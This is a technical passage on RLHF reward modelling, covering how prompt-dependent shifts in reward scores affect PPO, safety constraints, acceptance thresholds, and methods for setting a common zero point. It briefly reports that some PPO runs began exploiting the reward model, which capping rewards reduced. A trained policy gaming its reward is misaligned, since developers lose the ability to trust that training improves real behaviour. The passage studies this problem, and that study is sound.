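On the helpfulness task, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also tested the two parts of the formula separately and found that only the combination helped. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference to PPO, as the theory predicts for a change that doesn't affect the best policy. This result also suggests that the prompt shifts in this reward model did PPO little harm. Applying the log-sigmoid with zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than raw rewards.

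### Adding transformed rewards

The log-sigmoid also changes how rewards for different properties combine. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw rewards relative to the references both total 4.39, because the second response's very high harmlessness makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. If the judgements on the two properties are independent, these products are the chances that each response beats the reference on both.

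The balanced response's advantage depends on the zero point. If the helpfulness scores rise by 5 but the reference value stays the same, the products become 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.98 for the unbalanced one, which now ranks higher. Nearly every response now counts as helpful, so helpfulness has almost no influence. Shifting one reward model's scores for a prompt therefore arbitrarily changes how much the property it measures counts, and subtracting a baseline from the total can't reverse this.

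### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a plain sigmoid. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples M reference responses from the supervised model for each prompt and gives PPO the reward

(1/M) × Σ sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

The average sigmoid of the difference between the policy response's score and a reference response's score is the average probability, according to the reward model, that the policy's response would beat the reference. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, so the differences start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

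The table shows length-corrected win rates against the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on UltraFeedback. The judge was the language model DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Log-sigmoid, relative to the 85th percentile | 47.6 |
| Raw score, rescaled by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0 |
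| PAR | 70.8 |

The abstract claims a lead of at least 5 percentage points on this benchmark, but in the table PAR is only 3.8 points ahead of the rescaled score, or 4.4 points without the length correction. The rescaled score has no per-prompt zero point, so most of the improvement over raw scores didn't require one. The raw-score run had collapsed completely, with a KL weight of only 0.005. The log-sigmoid also did far better than the raw score, consistent with Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' findings, but the policy trained with it was only about as good as the supervised model it started from.

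PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten, whereas a sigmoid without a reference did much worse. But removing the reference both brings back the differences between prompts' levels and moves the average score away from the steep part of the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues emphasise the second effect. Comparing PAR with a version that subtracts the same well-chosen constant from every score before applying the sigmoid would show how much the per-prompt reference adds.

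They also state a theorem that, among increasing functions with values between 0 and 1, the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient. This can't be right as stated, because sigmoid(z − 100) is also such a function and has almost no variance over ordinary scores. It also leaves almost no gaps between those scores, so low variance alone is not a reason to choose a function or a level.

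### A fixed penalty for truncated responses

Developers limit the length of responses during training, so some are cut off before they finish. Lambert explains that frequent truncation makes scores unpredictable because the reward model rarely sees truncated text in its own training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reads the score at the token that marks the end of a response and doesn't use the learned score if this token is missing. Its reward models' outputs at other tokens were almost always negative.

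A common solution is to replace the score with a fixed penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives −10 as an example. The penalty stays the same when the prompt's other scores all shift by the same amount, as the next table shows for a group of three responses.

| | A | B | Truncated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Reward minus group mean | 4 | 3 | −7 |
| Reward after a shift of −20 | −19 | −20 | −10 |
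| Shifted reward minus group mean | −2.67 | −3.67 | 6.33 |

After the shift, training makes the truncated response more probable even with the baseline. A shift of −20 is extreme, but a shift of −3 would be enough if the penalty were −1.

A very large penalty would make this unlikely, but algorithms that divide by the standard deviation would then shrink the differences between the other responses. In the original group, GRPO would shrink the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.20. Subtracting 10 from the truncated response's learned score would keep the rewards equivalent under a shift, but they would still depend on the unpredictable score that the penalty is meant to replace. Setting the penalty a fixed distance below the prompt's other scores avoids depending on either that score or the shift.

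### Safety constraints

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. The policy has to maximise the expected reward while keeping

expected cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin chosen by the developer. Training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises the weight λ while the average cost plus d is above zero and lowers it when the constraint is met.

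If the cost model were trained only on comparisons, this limit would be arbitrary. Suppose d is 0 and every prompt has a harmful response with a cost of 0.5 and a harmless one with a cost of −0.5. Subtracting 2 from all costs gives −1.5 and −2.5, so even a policy that always gives the harmful response meets the constraint. Adding 2 gives 2.5 and 1.5, so no policy can meet the constraint, and λ rises until helpfulness has almost no effect on training.

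A per-prompt baseline fixes only part of this problem. For a given λ, the shift in the cost depends only on the prompt, so the baseline removes it from the policy update. But training sets λ from the raw average cost, which still contains the shift.

Dai and colleagues therefore also asked annotators whether each response was safe, meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. If y1 is the more harmful response in a pair, the cost model's loss is

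−log sigmoid(C(x, y1) − C(x, y2)) − log sigmoid(s1 × C(x, y1)) − log sigmoid(s2 × C(x, y2)),

where C is the cost and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The last two terms amount to comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is always 0. In the graph of comparisons, this links every response to a node with a fixed score. For a harmful response with a cost of 1 and a harmless one with a cost of −1, the loss is 0.75. Adding 3 to both costs raises it to 2.27, whereas the comparison term alone wouldn't change.

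The resulting zero is only approximate. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the study correctly classified 86 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe. Over those rounds, the share of responses annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable λ. A fixed weight needs no zero point, so the absolute labels were useful mainly for making the adjustment possible.

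Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the need for an absolute zero by requiring the policy's average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a chosen margin. Both averages use the same prompts, so any amount added to all of a prompt's scores cancels. This constraint guarantees only an improvement, so if the reference policy is very unsafe, a policy can meet it and still be unsafe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to keep every policy used during training within absolute limits, so it estimates the distance to each limit from absolute safety judgements.

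Another option is to adjust the limit to suit the cost model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the limit as a general threshold τ. If the constraint is on the average cost, the right τ can compensate even for shifts that vary between prompts, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same.

Using a fixed cost cut-off to classify individual responses as safe or harmful fails without a common zero point. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe if and only if its cost is at most 0, so the cost model's zero point must be correct on every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same cut-off to identify harmful responses, and a statistical guarantee about the learned cost, however strict, can't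 correct a cut-off that is in the wrong place.

### Acceptance thresholds

A chat service might show a response only if its score exceeds a threshold and otherwise generate another. If responses A and B score 1 and 0, a threshold of 0.5 accepts A and rejects B. Adding 10 to both scores would make the service accept both, and subtracting 10 would make it reject both. This filtering involves no optimiser, so a baseline used in training can't correct the shift. Subtracting the prompt's average reward before applying the threshold would remove the shift, but a response could then pass by being better than usual for that prompt without being good enough to show.

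The score levels of trained reward models carried information about quality on HelpSteer. For such models, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a single reference value for all prompts isn't meaningful. But we can't tell from comparisons alone whether a threshold is right, and thresholds chosen on HelpSteer accepted far more responses on HelpSteer2.

Caps on the reward during training also depend on the zero point. Fu and colleagues observed that several PPO runs began to exploit the reward model when the average score reached about 6, and that capping each reward at 5 reduced the problem. An equivalent reward model with 10 added to its scores would need a cap of 15 to have the same effect. If the zero point varies between prompts, a single cap can erase all the differences between responses' scores on some prompts and have no effect on others.

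### Comparing average rewards

Average reward is a common measure of a policy's progress. If two policies answer the same prompts, both averages contain the same average shift, so the difference between them is meaningful. Dai and colleagues compared their models this way, using the same evaluation prompts, reward model and cost model for each.

When two policies are scored on different prompts, the shifts no longer cancel. Suppose one policy gives A half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and another always gives A, for an average of 1. If the average shift is 2 on the weaker policy's prompts and −1 on the stronger policy's, the measured averages are 2.5 and 0, so the weaker policy scores higher. Within one training run, a change in the mix of prompts can also raise the average reward without any improvement in the policy. A baseline doesn't prevent this, because it changes the advantages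 and not the recorded rewards.

If both sets of prompts are random samples from the same pool, the shifts are equal on average and add only noise. The amount of noise depends on the share of score variance that is between prompts. If a prompt's level is the same for both policies, using different prompts for each policy multiplies the standard error of the difference by 1/√(1 − share). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured shares of 0.34 to 0.65, which give a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. A comparison on separate samples therefore needs 1.5 to 2.9 times as many prompts to be as precise as one on shared prompts.

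## How can reward scores be given a common zero point?

Developers can choose a zero point by convention, for example by setting the average score of the responses in the training data to zero, or they can measure one. A convention can make the scores of different reward models comparable, but it adds no information about whether the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another. Measuring that difference requires data that relate responses to different prompts, such as ratings.

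Suppose annotators compare two excellent poems written for the same prompt, then separately compare two poor answers to a tax question, and the better response in each pair wins 73 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, on a scale covering both prompts, the poems have qualities of 4 and 3 and the tax answers have qualities of 1 and 0. A reward model trained on these comparisons could just as well score the poems −2 and −3 and the tax answers 6 and 5, because the gap within each pair is still 1.

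### One constant for all prompts

The simplest convention is to subtract a single number from every score so that a chosen set of responses, such as human-written answers, averages zero. If the chosen set is the four responses in the example, the average is 1.5, and subtracting it gives −3.5 and −4.5 for the poems and 4.5 and 3.5 for the tax answers. A new critic no longer has to learn the constant, but each tax answer still scores 8 points more than the corresponding poem. Whitening across prompts also leaves the tax answers ahead.

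If developers recompute the constant they subtract from the rewards for every batch, the average score is always zero and no longer shows whether the policy is improving. If they fix it before training at, say, 0.5, a rise in the average raw reward to 0.9 appears as an average score of 0.4. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind, Reference-Frozen Normalization, to put the rewards for a medical question-answering model on a common scale. These rewards range from formatting checks to Bradley-Terry scores for correctness. The policy trains with GRPO, which cancels any constant added to a fixed weighted sum of rewards, so the common scale probably matters more here than the zero point.

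### Penalising the sum of two scores

Eisenstein and colleagues set a zero point for each pair of responses by adding a term to the reward model's loss. For one comparison, the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)) + η × (r(x, y+) + r(x, y−))²,

where η is a small positive weight. Their paper prints the new term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which taken literally would push the sum away from zero. The text makes clear that they want to pull it towards zero, as the loss above does.

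The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the second only on their sum. If each response has its own score and appears in only one pair, training can minimise the two terms separately. The comparisons still determine the gap d, and the second term makes the sum zero, so the scores are d/2 and −d/2. In the example, the poems get 0.5 and −0.5, and so do the tax answers. Every pair therefore averages zero, whether its responses are excellent or poor.

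Even a small penalty weight has a strong effect on scores that have shifted far from zero. At η = 0.01, scores of 11 and 10 incur a penalty of 4.41, which pulls each score down with a gradient of 0.42, larger than the comparison's own gradient of 0.27. For scores of 1 and 0, the penalty's gradient is only 0.02, so small differences between prompts disappear much more slowly.

If a response appears in several pairs, the penalty also affects the gaps between scores. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C, and the first response in each pair wins 73 per cent of the time. The comparisons alone give A, B and C scores such as 1, 0 and −1, so the scores sum to 1 in the first pair and −1 in the second. Adding a constant to every score cannot make both sums zero, so the penalty pulls the scores of A and C closer together. At η = 0.01, the gap in each pair shrinks from 1 to 0.91.

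This convention gives the models in an ensemble a similar zero point, as Eisenstein and colleagues need, because they all have the same target for the same training pairs. The minimum or median of their scores then becomes meaningful. The penalty doesn't apply to responses outside the training data, so the score levels for those responses depend on how each network generalises. If a policy's responses are better than the training responses to similar prompts, their scores should average above zero, which is useful for tracking progress.

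However, the penalty may also remove useful information. On HelpSteer, the score levels of reward models trained without the penalty helped to select better responses across prompts. A model whose scores averaged zero for every pair would lose that benefit.

### Learning an offset and subtracting it

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate each prompt's reward level and subtract it before reinforcement learning. They had noticed that fine-tuned models tended to favour one format, whatever the prompt requested. They attribute this to the training responses, which always follow the requested format. The comparisons therefore include no technical articles written in response to a request for an advertisement, for example, and the reward model may give technical articles high scores on every prompt.

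Their reward model has a second linear layer, which reads the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt and outputs an offset C(x). The loss gains the term

η × [(r(x, y+) − C(x))² + (r(x, y−) − C(x))²].

The best C(x) for a pair is the average of its two scores, so the layer learns to predict each prompt's average reward. PPO then receives r(x, y) − C(x). In the example, C(x) would approach −2.5 for the poems and 5.5 for the tax answers, and subtracting it would bring each pair's average close to zero.

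When C(x) equals the average of the two responses' rewards, the added term is ηd²/2, where d is the gap between them. The term penalises this gap but doesn't fix the prompt's reward level. At η = 0.05, the weight used in the experiments, a gap that would be 1 with comparisons alone shrinks to 0.80.

The language model processes text from left to right, so it computes C(x) before it reaches the response. Every response to a prompt therefore gets the same offset, and subtracting it can't change which response scores higher. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for an advertising phrase. The ordinary reward model scored a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15, while the model trained with the offset scored them −5.76 and −4.19. The order changed because the second model had learned different scores, not because of the subtraction. Collecting comparisons between responses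 in different formats to the same prompt would address the format problem more directly.

The next table compares Llama-2-7B models trained with PPO on each reward model, and in the last row the reward models themselves.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With offset |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 31.7 | 31.0 |
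| TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| MT-Bench, chat over two turns | 3.09 | 2.98 |
| Reward-model score on chat comparisons | 89.7 | 74.0 |

The results are mixed. The gain on TruthfulQA only brings the language model back to roughly the 38.8 it scored before RLHF. The reward model also became much worse at judging chat responses, and Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their added constraints reduce its accuracy.

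The offset worked better when combined with methods that remove the reward model's preference for long responses. Adding it to one such method, ODIN, raised the MT-Bench score from 3.12 to 3.21, and a version that corrects for length and offset jointly reached 3.67. But these versions change the reward model's training in several ways, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the subtraction. A clearer test would run PPO twice with the same reward model, subtracting C(x) in only one run.

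### Subtracting the average of reference responses

Another way to estimate a prompt's level is to score new responses to it. The centered reward is

r(x, y) − average of r(x, y_ref) over m reference responses.

Subtracting the average score of m reference responses to the same prompt makes zero mean that a response is as good as the average reference response, according to the reward model. This exactly cancels any constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt, even on prompts unlike those in the training data, whereas a learned offset removes only as much of that constant as it predicts. The method requires m extra responses per prompt. If the reward's standard deviation between reference responses is 1, the average of twelve has a standard error of 0.29. This error is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it affects only comparisons between prompts.

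The meaning of a centered score depends on who wrote the reference responses. In the example, suppose a writer's responses have an average quality of 2 on both prompts. The centered scores are then 2 and 1 for the poems and −1 and −2 for the tax answers, which puts all four responses in the right order. If the writer is instead excellent at poetry and poor at tax, with averages of 3.5 and 0.5, both pairs get 0.5 and −0.5. Centering measures the level only if the reference responses are equally good on every prompt. Otherwise, the zero point is just a convention.

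This may help explain why centering lowered the quality of the responses that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected across prompts. The size of the loss varied with the source of the references. Using six references from the Qwen model alone, instead of twelve from two small models, lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points. Using six from the Llama model alone changed it by −0.04 to +0.04 points, depending on the reward model. Six from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, did less harm than six from either of the others. On news summaries, references from the dataset's own summarisation systems did more harm than newly generated ones for all six reward models.

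### The normalising operator

The operator that Rafailov and colleagues define also takes its zero point from reference responses, but it subtracts

β × log(average of e^(r(x, y)/β) under the reference policy)

instead of the plain average. This gives high rewards extra weight. As β falls, the zero point approaches the best response that the reference policy can give.

This makes the zero point hard to estimate from samples. Suppose one response in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the operator should subtract 0.31. But 90 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 responses contains none with a reward of 1, so the estimate is 0.

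Wang, Gui and colleagues avoid this calculation in MPO. They start with a separate policy for each objective, all trained with the same β and reference policy. These policies' probabilities already determine the normalised rewards. MPO raises each policy's probabilities to the power of a weight, multiplies them together and rescales the result. The weights add up to 1, and for the max-min objective MPO uses the weights that minimise the average logarithm of the rescaling factor.

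In the earlier example with two reward models, the weights are 0.56 for Model 1 and 0.44 for Model 2, and the combined policy is the same compromise as before. MPO still has to sample responses to find the weights, which introduces error. Wang, Gui and colleagues prove that this error shrinks as MPO draws more samples per prompt and takes more steps.

The table shows how each convention scores the poems and tax answers. For the operator, the reference policy gives each of the two responses to a prompt a probability of 0.5.

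| | Better poem | Worse poem | Better tax answer | Worse tax answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Raw score | −2 | −3 | 6 | 5 |
| Minus one constant | −3.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Penalty on the sum | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Minus references equally good on both prompts | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Minus references better at poetry | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Normalising operator, β = 1 | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.38 | −0.62 |

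The poems score higher than the tax answers only when scores are measured against references of equal quality, because the example then supplies information that the comparisons don't contain.

### Ratings of single responses

When annotators rate each response on a fixed scale, a 4 is supposed to mean the same for a poem as for a tax answer. A reward model that learns to predict the ratings therefore takes its zero point from that scale for every prompt.

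This assumes that annotators use the scale consistently. Suppose a strict annotator rates everything half a point too low. If this annotator rates all the responses to a prompt, the gaps between them are unaffected, but the prompt's average is half a point too low. If a different annotator rates each response, differences in strictness distort the gaps but partly cancel out in the average. Using one annotator per prompt is therefore better for measuring gaps, and using several is better for measuring averages. Annotators may also grade a response against what seems possible for that prompt, which would hide real differences between prompts however many annotators there are.

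The matched training runs by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide the best evidence that ratings help, since correct average ratings improved selection across prompts. On HelpSteer2 pairs, correct averages also raised the quality of selected responses by 0.08 points over permuted averages and 0.06 over no averages. But in that experiment the model with correct averages was also better at ranking responses to the same prompt, so the levels may not explain the whole gain.

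Developers can combine ratings with comparisons, so that the comparisons help determine the gaps between scores and the ratings determine their levels. Two of the larger reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined, both from NVIDIA, combine the Bradley-Terry loss with a loss for predicting HelpSteer2 ratings.

Ratings can also recalibrate a reward model after training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted helpfulness from a prompt's average reference score and a response's distance from that average, with a separate weight for each. They fitted the weights on half of HelpSteer and used the predictions to select responses in the other half. Compared with selecting by raw scores, this changed the selected responses' average helpfulness by only −0.01 to +0.02 points.

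### Satisfaction inferred from conversations

Ratings are expensive, but users of chat services often reveal what they think of a response in their next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17 per cent expressed dissatisfaction, 1 per cent satisfaction, and 82 per cent neither.

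A language model sorted the reactions into explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, plus a neutral category for unclear cases. Relevant follow-up questions counted as positive engagement. Peng and colleagues reclassified about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had reacted positively to a similar request within two turns, and discarded the other neutral cases. This left 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

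For each response, the reward model predicts the probability that the label exceeds 1, that it exceeds 2 and that it exceeds 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. The labels have the same meaning for every prompt, so once the model fits the data, shifting the scores would change the predicted probabilities and raise the loss.

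The level now depends on how readily users complain. If programmers report errors because their code fails to run, while users who asked for a poem just leave, code will get a lower level than poetry even when the responses are equally good. Users may also object to correct responses. The researchers found 572 cases of users reacting badly to a justified refusal, about 0.3 per cent of the data. When these labels were left uncorrected, the smaller reward model scored the correct refusal higher in 28.5 per cent of test pairs, compared with 90.4 per cent when they were corrected. On harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should win, its accuracy was 97.0 per cent without the correction and 72.0 per cent with it.

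Peng and colleagues tested comparisons across prompts on 948 held-out responses, each labelled by whether the user had reacted well or badly. They measured how often a randomly chosen well-received response scored higher than a randomly chosen badly received one. WildReward clearly beat several reward models trained on preference pairs. But the test labels came from the same source as WildReward's training labels and were produced by a similar procedure, which gave it an advantage. The models' input also included the earlier conversation, so a model could do well partly by detecting users who were already annoyed.

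Independent evidence is less favourable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the 8-billion-parameter WildReward model to select responses on HelpSteer. The selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.24, within the range for the six other reward models. Centering WildReward's scores lowered this average by 0.17 points, so the level of its scores was informative, but it gave the model no visible advantage over models trained in other ways.

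Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with online DPO, using the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM, another reward model. This shows that satisfaction labels can teach a reward model to rank responses to the same prompt. It doesn't test the levels of the scores, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt wouldn't change which two responses are used.

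### Comparisons between responses to different prompts

Annotators could also compare a poem with a tax answer directly. The Bradley-Terry probability that response y1 to prompt x1 beats response y2 to prompt x2 is

sigmoid(r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y2)).

In the example, the worse poem has a quality of 3 and the better tax answer a quality of 1, so the poem should win 88 per cent of the time. The raw scores of −3 and 6 imply that the poem almost never wins, so the loss is 9 each time it does. Training on such comparisons would move the two prompts' levels towards their correct difference.

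A judgement that compares responses to two different prompts can link those prompts' groups of responses in the graph of comparisons. If the responses to each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts already form a connected group, 32,999 such links could connect all the groups, leaving one free constant shared by all the scores. But with only one noisy judgement per link, estimates of the groups' relative levels would be very imprecise, and the errors would add up along chains of links.

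*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models were compared 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but preference datasets often contain only N/2 for N responses. A reward model can work with so few because it predicts scores from features that different responses share. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that comparing responses to different prompts is better than comparing only responses to the same prompt.

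The argument assumes that every response has a definite value on a single scale and that annotators' personal biases add the same amount of noise to every comparison. Comparing responses to different prompts could violate both assumptions. An annotator who enjoys poetry might choose the poem regardless of its quality, and another might choose the tax answer because tax matters more. The instructions would need to specify whether annotators should judge how well each response answers its own prompt or which response is more valuable overall.

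Comparisons between responses to different prompts are probably harder to make than comparisons within a prompt. If annotators were only half as consistent on them, a true gap of 1 would produce a win rate of 62 per cent instead of 73, and training with the usual loss would fit a gap of 0.5. The reward model would underestimate differences between prompts relative to differences within them. Fitting a separate consistency factor for comparisons between prompts could correct this, provided the dataset also contains enough comparisons within prompts.

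Even perfect comparisons between responses to different prompts leave one constant undetermined, because adding the same number to every score changes none of the comparisons. They can show that a poem is 2 points better than a tax answer, but not whether either is good enough to show a user. Setting an acceptance threshold still requires absolute judgements, such as labels of acceptable and unacceptable responses. Labels for a small sample of prompts could be enough once the comparisons have put all the scores on one scale.
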